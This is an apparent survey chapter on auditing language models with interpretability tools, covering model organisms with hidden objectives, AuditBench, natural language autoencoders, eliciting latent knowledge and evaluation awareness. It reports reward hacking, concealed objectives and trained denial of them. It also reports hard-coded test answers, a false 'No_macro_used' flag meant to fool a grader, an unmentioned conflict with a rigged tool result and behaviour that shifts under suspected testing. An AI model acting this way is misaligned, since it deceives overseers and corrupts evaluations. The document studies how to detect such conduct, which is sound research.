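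A worst-case hardness proof concerns the most difficult networks anyone could construct, and trained networks may be easier. For example, Hadad and colleagues use a solver for another intractable problem to find lower bounds on circuit size, and some of their circuits match the bound exactly. But the hardness results mean that success on familiar models doesn't guarantee success on the next one, especially if someone designed that model to be hard to interpret. Checking a proposed circuit can also be hard, because exact verification of ReLU networks is intractable in the worst case. Hadad and colleagues therefore limited the main part of each query to 45 seconds and recorded some results as unknown.

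### Estimates without a guarantee

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case estimates may help. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, studies such estimates and calls them heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument treats the parts of a model as independent unless someone finds a connection between them. Suppose there are 100 unexplained errors, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for a total as large as 1. If the errors are independent, the typical size of the total is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. But if an unnoticed connection gives all the errors the same sign, the size of the total is 1, and nothing in the argument shows that the estimate is wrong.

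The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts this weaker standard because it wants to estimate the probability of rare disasters. Its *Competing with sampling* considers how to estimate how often a detector would mark a model's output as catastrophic. If one input in a billion leads to a catastrophe, a million random tests will almost certainly find none. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the model's structure can do at least as well.

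The latest result supports this for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, shows how to estimate an MLP's average output over random inputs without running it. The method works through the layers, calculating summary statistics for the distribution of activations, starting with the mean and variance. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. Some needed less than a hundredth of the operations for the same accuracy, and the advantage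 was even greater for rare outputs.

These networks have random weights, so their parts are close to independent. Training makes the parts depend on each other, and a good estimate has to account for this. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, the Alignment Research Center says that matching sampling on a model with 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough. It has also announced a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

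Some trained behaviour may have no short explanation. ARC tries to make this question precise with its computational no-coincidence conjecture. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a type of wide random network as a test case, because its outputs are nearly independent and a striking pattern among them would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

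### A correct certificate for the wrong property

Checking that a proof is correct does not show that the proved property matters. For image classification, Hadad and colleagues require the circuit and the network to agree, within δ, only on the score for the correct class. Suppose the network sees a 3 and gives "3" a score of 8 and "8" a score of 5. With δ = 2, the value they use for digits, a circuit that gives "3" a score of 7 and "8" a score of 9 would meet the guarantee but misclassify the image as an 8. A user who wants the circuit to make the same decisions as the network needs a certificate about the difference between the scores of different classes.

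The dataset guarantee can also be correct but useless. If a search ignored its data and always returned the same arbitrary circuit, that circuit would win every vote and get the full value of r. The certificate would show that the circuit doesn't depend on the examples, but the circuit could have nothing to do with the behaviour.

Real inputs may also fall outside the certified range. The digit certificates allow each pixel to change by up to 0.01. Moving a handwritten 3 one pixel to the right leaves it readable, but pixels along its edges can change from black to white, so the certificate no longer applies to the moved digit.

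The guarantee for the largest-number task is about average accuracy over every possible input, with all inputs counted equally. An accuracy of 95.31 per cent allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers. If a user sent only inputs that the model gets wrong, its accuracy for that user would be zero, and the guarantee would still be correct.

For language models, even stating the range of inputs that a proof should cover is difficult. To certify that a model uses a "Russian speaker" feature to choose the language of its reply, a researcher would have to define the set of conversations for which this should hold. A verifier could use a list of templates with blanks for names, foods and cities, but nobody has a formal definition of every conversation that a native Russian speaker might have with a chatbot.

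## Testing methods on models whose properties are known

Researchers can measure how often an explanation tool is right about models whose properties they already know, although nobody can prove that it works on every conversation. They build or train a model to have a certain property, give it to a person or an AI agent who doesn't know the property, and compare the findings with the truth.

A tool with a high success rate can still be unreliable if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose a tool reports a hidden loyalty in 80 per cent of the models that have one and in 10 per cent of those that don't. If 5 models in every 100 have a hidden loyalty, the tool will correctly flag 4 of them and wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the other 95, so fewer than a third of its reports will be true.

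### Networks built to a specification

Researchers know a mechanism best when they have written it themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. A program might mark every "x" in a text and then compute what fraction of the tokens so far are marked. Because the researcher knows which component carries out each step, they can check whether a circuit search finds the right components. But compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones, and according to the paper, researchers are unlikely ever to compile a full language model this way.

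*InterpBench* (2024) takes a compiled network as the reference and trains a second network until swapping activations inside it has the same effect as the matching swap in the reference. The second network therefore has a known circuit, but its weights come from training. These swaps, called interchange interventions, are normally used to test an explanation, but here they provide the training target. The paper includes 85 such networks and another that follows a simplified version of GPT-2's published circuit for completing names, with only six layers of four attention heads each.

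The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they locate a variable, such as the carried digit in a sum, within an activation. Gradient-based scores and methods that learn which connections to keep did best on circuits. Distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled swaps, did best on variables, while SAE features were no better than plain neurons.

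*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition built on the benchmark. The competition scored circuits by the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method does well if its small circuits reproduce the behaviour. This score doesn't require a list of the correct parts, but it doesn't distinguish between explanations that reproduce the behaviour equally well, so both analysts of the XOR network would get the same score. Combining several methods helped, as did dropping components whose contribution was unstable.

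On the variable track, methods that used non-linear functions during training improved substantially. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues give reason for caution about this result, because their non-linear maps also matched an algorithm to untrained networks.

### A model with a hidden objective

Compiled networks are useful for testing circuit searches, but they have no hidden properties to uncover. Researchers therefore train a property into a language model and call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

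In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model tries to get high scores from its reward model, the automated judge that scores a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a version that anyone can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

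Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and some are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. An auditor who notices the model adding chocolate to recipes has found a symptom, but the root cause is that the model exploits what it has learned are errors in reward models.

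*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the hidden objective. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. An auditor with a search tool can find the training documents about the Oxford paper without learning anything about the model's activations, so a team's success doesn't show that interpretability tools work.

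Human players also can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an investigator agent, an AI with tools and instructions to find what is hidden in another model. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the synthetic documents but failed with one trained on other text. The successful SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search the documents.

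### An audit without the training data

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same task to agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They trained the NLA, and an SAE for comparison, on general text that didn't include the documents about the Oxford paper. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original game. Its access to conversation, the NLA, the SAE and training-data search varied between runs.

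Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. A report succeeded if it established that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon, whether by naming the Oxford study, finding training data that described the biases, or finding internal evidence that the model labelled its own behaviour as reward-model bias. An earlier rubric had given too little credit for internal evidence, so the researchers added a clause. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, and then left it unchanged for all runs. The added clause seems fair, but it favours tools that produce internal evidence. Agreement on reports used to adjust the rubric is also weaker evidence of the grader's accuracy than agreement on new reports would be.

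Agents with an NLA found the root cause without access to training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions throughout the reply, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration, because they had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

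The NLA did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents. These agents found the documents almost immediately and did better than agents with access to all the data, which mostly searched the later training stages. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents identified. It helped by connecting a symptom to its cause, but even this depended on the layer. NLAs trained at a later layer produced text that named individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

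The comparison with the SAE isn't quite fair, because the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation and its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford paper. It may have drawn on this knowledge as well as the activation when it described the chocolate. This may not matter to an auditor looking for the root cause, but it matters for a claim about what the activation encodes. One control would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from a version of Claude without the hidden objective and see whether it still mentions reward models.

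### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A result from one model may depend on how its makers trained it. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others appear only in particular contexts, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests that appears in policy discussions.

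The team trained each behaviour into some models with conversations that demonstrated it, and into others with 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the models then confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave them only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while KTO also used their confessions as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of training them in and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

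The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model found the planted behaviour among them. The experiment ran 16 audits for each of the 56 models in each configuration, or 11,648 in total.

The most useful black-box tools change how the agent prompts the target. In text completion, the target continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. Each tool had a basic version and an assisted version, in which another model wrote and ran many varied prompts.

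| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Basic text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Assisted text completion's 58.0 per cent success rate is an average over very different models. The method succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits of document-trained models with SFT and 82.6 per cent of those with KTO, which leaves an average of about 31 per cent for the models trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may write similar documents when asked to continue a text.

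The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, which reads an activation as a list of likely next words. Their average effect also depended on the training:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | SFT | less than 1 point |
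| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

These averages combine tools that performed very differently. On the document-trained models with SFT, honesty steering lowered success by 11 points, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for chat alone. On models sceptical of AI regulation, for example, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles, but 15 with assisted prefilling and 15 with assisted text completion.

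Sheshadri and colleagues had refined the tools on 12 of the models, all trained with SFT, which may partly explain why the white-box gains didn't carry over to the KTO models. The hardest targets were the models trained on conversations and with KTO, where no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. All 56 models have a hidden behavior and the agent gets ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none.

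### Why a working tool may not help an agent

Some tools produced good evidence when researchers examined their output directly, but the agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often use a tool badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions work better partly because they don't rely on the agent to think of good prompts or to call the tool repeatedly.

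A noisy tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

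Finally, an agent may see the right evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One target hard-coded the answers to programming tests it couldn't pass. The SAE produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of giving the target a test it couldn't pass. This also happens with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of another model described its enthusiasm growing over each conversation, which agents mistook for sycophancy.

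Better agents may close some of this gap. For now, a tool's score when tested on its own overestimates its usefulness in an audit.

### Training an NLA for longer can make it worse

Researchers can know the correct answer without planting an objective in the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing, tests NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks where the answer comes from labelled texts or from an experiment on the model.

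The latent-knowledge tests cover facts that a model may infer but not report, such as a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B usually answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the same test wouldn't reveal hidden knowledge in a stronger model.

Another test examines why Qwen got a question wrong. Qwen sees 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the correct option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. If it answers the last one wrongly, the researchers remove the misleading square and ask again. A changed answer shows that the square influenced the model. A judge must then determine from the NLA's description alone whether the square influenced the original answer. In a third test, a broken tool makes a clerical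 task impossible, and the judge looks for signs that Qwen knows it has invented the result. That test was too noisy to compare different NLAs.

Bazzani and Mossing trained several versions of the NLA for 500 steps and tracked their scores. All of them rose steeply in the first 100 steps. After that, recovery of a secret word from models trained to conceal it kept improving for most of training, while the scores for hints and authors' ages stayed flat. The scores for book periods and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell, even though reconstruction was still improving.

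They suggest a different explanation for each pattern. Where scores stayed flat, the activations may contain no more information. Where scores fell, the information may be present but help little with reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaces it with information that helps more. Where scores kept rising, the verbalizer may still have been learning to report information that the reward already favours. An auditor who chose the NLA with the best reconstruction could therefore have a worse tool for some questions.

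Changing the training helped more than extending it. The best version received activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions. In the last 50 training steps, a judge also rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised claims that the text contradicted. This made the claims considerably more accurate, but using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged.

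### From planted properties to natural ones

An auditor wants to find properties that nobody planted. To apply a test result to them, the auditor has to assume four things:

1. The tool finds planted properties in test models.
2. It does so by detecting the property, not a by-product of the training that planted it.
3. A property that arises in ordinary training leaves similar evidence.
4. The auditor of a real model has the same help as the tester, such as a copy of the model from before it acquired the property.

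If all four assumptions hold, the tool should find natural properties about as often as planted ones. AuditBench supports the first assumption only for some tools and training methods. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known objection to the second and third.

Researchers compared 33 model organisms with the models they were trained from. They ran both versions on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. These average differences revealed the planted property even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added one of these differences to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model responded to a request for a joke with a method for making a cake.

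An agent with these readings and up to five questions identified the general subject of training for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent with 50 questions and no readings. Minder and colleagues think the model overfits. Every training example concerns baking, so representing baking all the time reduces the training error. When they removed this constant signal, the models predicted the baking documents less well, but two of the three they tested predicted ordinary text better. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no such trace.

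A tool could do well on models with planted properties by detecting a subject that is active everywhere, but miss a behavior that a model learned from examples scattered among millions of others.

Minder and colleagues propose mixing unrelated text into the training data. When they added as much unrelated text as original training data, none of their agents reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. But in one small Llama model, even a little unrelated text also weakened the planted beliefs, which may partly explain why the trace faded.

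In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by making models that expressed the same quirk about equally often, whatever the training method. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 models with about a billion parameters each. Mixing in unrelated data is not a dependable remedy, because in eight comparisons with activation oracles it lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

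Two other ways of adding the quirks made them harder to find. The first mixes the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training, instead of adding it afterwards. This is closer to how a natural property arises, but it is expensive and requires the original data. The second, distillation, trains a fresh model on the outputs of a model that already has the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 per cent of the time in distilled models, compared with 41.1 per cent in the others. When Szablewski and colleagues varied the order of the training data, it made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain such gaps.

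These methods address the complaint that planted properties are too easy to find, but a harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. Nobody knows whether a natural secret loyalty would look more like the quirk in a distilled model or the one in an ordinary model organism. Szablewski and colleagues and the AuditBench team therefore both recommend testing each tool on models made with many training methods. If planted properties are unusually easy to find, a tool's failures are more informative than its successes, because a tool that misses them is unlikely to find properties that leave fainter traces.

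The assumption about equal help is doubtful too. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing the model with its earlier version, and many frontier models have no suitable version for comparison. Minder and colleagues found that an older checkpoint, from before chatbot training, worked about as well in their tests. But they were still looking for the strong trace left by a narrow final stage of training, and a natural property may not leave such a trace.

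A model with a planted property also hides it only as well as its makers trained it to. For another blind auditing game, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to evade the audit. An audit that catches these models may therefore still miss one that conceals its sabotage.

### Scoring explanations on natural behaviour

Another way round the problem is to use behaviour that nobody planted and find its causes by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, do this by editing prompts. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing this function:

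randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With max = 10 and min = 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled it.

An AI agent found thousands of such behaviours, mostly in real conversations with chatbots, and tested possible causes. Each experiment became a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if the change was 15 points or less. They left out the cases in between.

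Each tool was scored on how much it helped Claude Opus 4.8 estimate how likely each claim was to be true. Claude always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. A tool that explained the behaviour should have improved the estimates. They were scored by the probability that a true claim gets a higher rating than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this figure by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tested, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Other predictor models and a second target model gave the same result.

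The tools influenced the predictions but misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with planted models. In an auditing game, a concept that appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt is a strong clue. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part of the prompt matters.

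They also question how much NLAs help generate hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to older Claude models, without the causes, and asked for five guesses each time. For the unexpected replies in Russian and other languages, Opus 4.1's first guess was the actual cause, faulty training data, in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 guessed it first in three attempts and had it among its first three guesses in six. The NLA may therefore have been less necessary to that discovery than it seemed, although tools could still help spot strange behaviour across many transcripts.

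This evaluation covers only behaviours that anyone able to edit the prompt could explain without a tool. Karvonen and colleagues defend it as a proxy because failure on questions we can check is a bad sign for those we can't. They didn't allow steering or patching, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore counts against reading activations as a way to explain behaviour, but not against interpretability in general. The link between cause and behaviour may be in the activations in a form that current tools don't report, or it may be visible only in the weights and circuits that connect activations.

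## Claims about beliefs and motives that cannot be observed

Editing a prompt can show whether a parameter's name misled Gemma, but no such experiment shows whether a model believed it was in a test or meant to mislead whoever graded its work. A belief here is a statement that the model encodes and relies on as a fact when it chooses what to write, and a motive is a goal that it relies on in the same way. Overseers often care most about claims about beliefs and motives, but nobody has the correct answers to check them against.

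### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The AI then chooses the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some of these actions might put a fake picture in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

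Their argument that ordinary training may fail to produce an honest reporter runs roughly as follows:

1. The answers that matter most concern situations that people can't judge from the camera.
2. Nobody can label those situations reliably.
3. The reporter therefore learns from situations that people can judge, and its labels record what people believe.
4. A reporter that predicts what a person would believe fits these labels as well as one that reports what the predictor represents.
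5. Training may produce either one, and they can disagree in the situations that matter most.

Christiano and colleagues call the first kind of reporter a human simulator and the second a direct translator.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (training) | Yes | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft (training) | No | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
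| Theft behind a fake picture | No | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the people who label the training data make a mistake, the human simulator even has an advantage, because it reproduces the mistake.

### Better data and better reporters

One reply is to create hard cases with known answers. A person operates the vault, tampers with the camera in ways that would fool an onlooker, and labels the result. A reporter that simulates the onlooker will now get some training cases wrong, but it could simulate someone more careful instead. If people could think of 100 software flaws in the camera, the reporter could check for all 100 and match the labels again. It would fail only when the AI used a flaw that no person would think of, perhaps one that depends on unknown physics. Planted properties have a similar limit, since the makers of a test model know the answers only for properties they thought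 to plant.

AI assistants could help people understand more of what the predictor knows. But Christiano and colleagues argue that assistants may never be able to explain all of it, because learning to predict something may take much less computation than learning to explain it. For example, a future model might predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the computation needed by a model that could also explain why.

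Other replies use differences in structure to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people reason, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator unless the dictionary is very long. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, defining "diamond" in its terms could be harder than modelling a person.

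A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that this would work with a well-chosen dataset. They also suggest comparing answers across inputs. A reporter that mentions tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical scene where the tampering is harder to see is probably simulating a person. They conclude that such measures make the wrong reporter less likely but do not rule it out.

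These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that still work on systems much more capable than people. They also think a reporter might well learn direct translation on its own, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. An auditor of a current model could accept a method that usually works, but would need evidence that it does.

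An NLA avoids part of the argument because its main training doesn't use human labels. But the verbalizer's warm start makes it a simulator of Claude Opus 4.5's guesses, and the reconstruction reward doesn't require that to change. Denamganaï argues that any experiment that labels a description as true or false of an activation either solves the problem of latent knowledge or assumes it away.

Motives are even harder to verify. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain facts about the world and set aside questions about what an AI is trying to do. Someone could eventually open the vault and look for the diamond, but no similar inspection would confirm a motive.

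### Measuring something nobody can see

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure anxiety. They can't compare a questionnaire with a person's true level of anxiety, but they can predict how the scores should change. Scores should be higher just before an exam than on holiday, fall after successful treatment, and rise with other signs such as heart rate. If the scores follow this pattern, the questionnaire probably measures anxiety or something closely related to it.

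Agreement between methods is called convergent evidence, and it is strongest when the methods fail independently. Suppose two tools each wrongly report that a model suspects a test in 10 per cent of transcripts. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same transcript 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If both are triggered by the word "test" in the prompt, they will be wrong about the same 10 per cent of transcripts, so the second tool adds no evidence.

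An anxiety questionnaire can pass these checks and still measure excitement, which also rises before an exam and speeds up the heart. To tell the two apart, the psychologist needs to give the questionnaire in a situation that produces excitement without anxiety, such as a birthday party.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it expects a test could pass every safety evaluation and still be dangerous. In one test, Anthropic checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a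 constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure such awareness, the researchers did the following for each transcript:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls.
2. They used the NLA to describe the activation at each token.
3. They had a grader model decide whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation.
4. They counted the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions did.

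The grader has to tell references to a test of the model from remarks about a task's format. "Consistent with swebench task format" counts, because SWE-bench is a well-known benchmark for coding models, but "Indian chemistry exam format" doesn't. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them. Another grader looked for awareness in the model's own words.

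They then changed the conditions in three ways that should affect how likely the model thinks it is that it's in a test.

The researchers compared 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use. In 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the measure detected awareness of being tested in two, or 4 per cent, which they treat as a rough noise floor. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote.

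The noise floor is uncertain because it rests on two cases in 50, which give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 per cent. A reading just above 5 per cent is therefore weak evidence of awareness. Both Claude Code cases were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure may respond to testing as a topic as well as to the model's belief that it is being tested.

To steer the model, the researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt that tells the model it is being tested and a matched prompt that doesn't, then added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the NLA's reading and steering away lowered it. The prompts stayed the same, so the effect isn't just the NLA responding to the look of a benchmark question. But the added direction might insert the idea of a test, which the NLA then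 reads back, without changing what the model believes.

They also reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from an earlier audit that had steered only away from awareness. Six had readings that started near zero, so they could barely fall. Readings on the other three fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The readings stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several differences were within the noise. Nobody inserted the idea of a test here, but the rewriting also removed the benchmark format. The NLA might detect that format even when the model doesn't suspect a test.

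Recognising a benchmark's format doesn't explain the effect of steering, and inserting the idea of a test doesn't explain the effect of realistic prompts, so neither of these simple explanations accounts for both results. A third explanation fits all the results. The model may represent the situation as test-like but not rely on this when it acts. Conversations with people who design tests would help to separate the topic of testing from the model's belief that it is being tested. The two Claude Code cases suggest that the measure might perform poorly in such conversations.

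### A relative measure

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't interpret a reading of 20 per cent as a 20 per cent belief that the model is in a test. The number depends on an arbitrary rule. If each token had an independent probability p of a description that shows awareness, the probability of at least one in 50 would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

With p = 0.001, this is about 5 per cent. Sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would nearly double it, even though the model would be the same. They therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

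Even comparisons can be misleading if the responses have very different lengths. Suppose 50 tokens of a response express awareness. In a response of 500 tokens, p is 0.1 and a sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. In a response of 5,000 tokens, p is 0.01 and the chance falls to about 40 per cent.

Sampling may partly explain why the NLA reading in the blackmail test was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, since the responses were thousands of tokens long and the passages about testing were short. But it isn't the whole explanation, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even the NLA descriptions of tokens right next to these passages didn't indicate awareness. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

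Researchers could also ask the model. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this the most common way to find out what a model knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that a follow-up question might track awareness, but they warn that the question may lead the model to combine clues it hadn't combined while doing the task, and that a deceptive model might lie. They suspect a verbalizer adds less inference of its own because it sees only one activation, but they haven't shown this. Asking would still be a useful second method, since it can fail for different reasons.

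### Three audits as chains of evidence

The evaluation-awareness study compares many transcripts, whereas an audit usually starts with one strange transcript. The auditor then has to connect a measurement of the model's internals to a cause, often through several steps, some better supported than others.

In the case of the replies in Russian, early mentions of Russian in the NLA descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they later found. The data is the strongest evidence because anyone with access to it can check it without trusting the NLA.

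The claim about the model's belief is less secure, because the data could have taught the model to switch languages without the model first concluding that the user was "really" Russian. This uncertainty hardly matters for fixing the training data, but it is a serious problem for anyone who cites the case as proof that an NLA can read beliefs.

In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that answer. The descriptions referred to deception and incorrectness only at the token where Opus misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think Opus noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

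They checked this account with attribution graphs built from SAE features. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, before it used the tool. When it wrote the final answer, the model attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own. This is the strongest evidence for the account because the graph doesn't depend on a verbalizer, which might produce a plausible but false explanation.

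The graph explains why the model wrote 491 but not why it didn't mention 492. The system prompt said that users couldn't see tool outputs, for security reasons, though it also told the model to report results accurately. The model may have decided to hide the conflict, or it may have treated the conflict as something it wasn't supposed to discuss. The only evidence against a plan to deceive is that earlier descriptions don't mention one, but the blackmail test shows that an NLA can miss a thought even next to the words that express it. Rerunning the test without the sentence about hidden outputs would help to distinguish these explanations.

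During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model's visible output contained no such reasoning.

The script is the strongest evidence, because anyone can see that it uses a macro and contains a declaration that it doesn't. The claim about the motive depends on the NLA. The model might have set the variable when it still planned to obey the instruction, then used a macro without going back to change it. It might also have learned in training that such declarations earn higher scores, without representing that anyone would be misled. The verbalizer could also have recognised the false declaration and described cheating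 because that is the obvious explanation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this case with the experiment in which a formula rewarded even numbers. That experiment supports the general claim that NLAs can detect unspoken information about rewards, but it used a different model and a much simpler task. A direct test would be to edit "grader" out of the macro descriptions, steer Mythos Preview with the difference, and check whether the false declaration disappears.

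### Internal evidence in system cards

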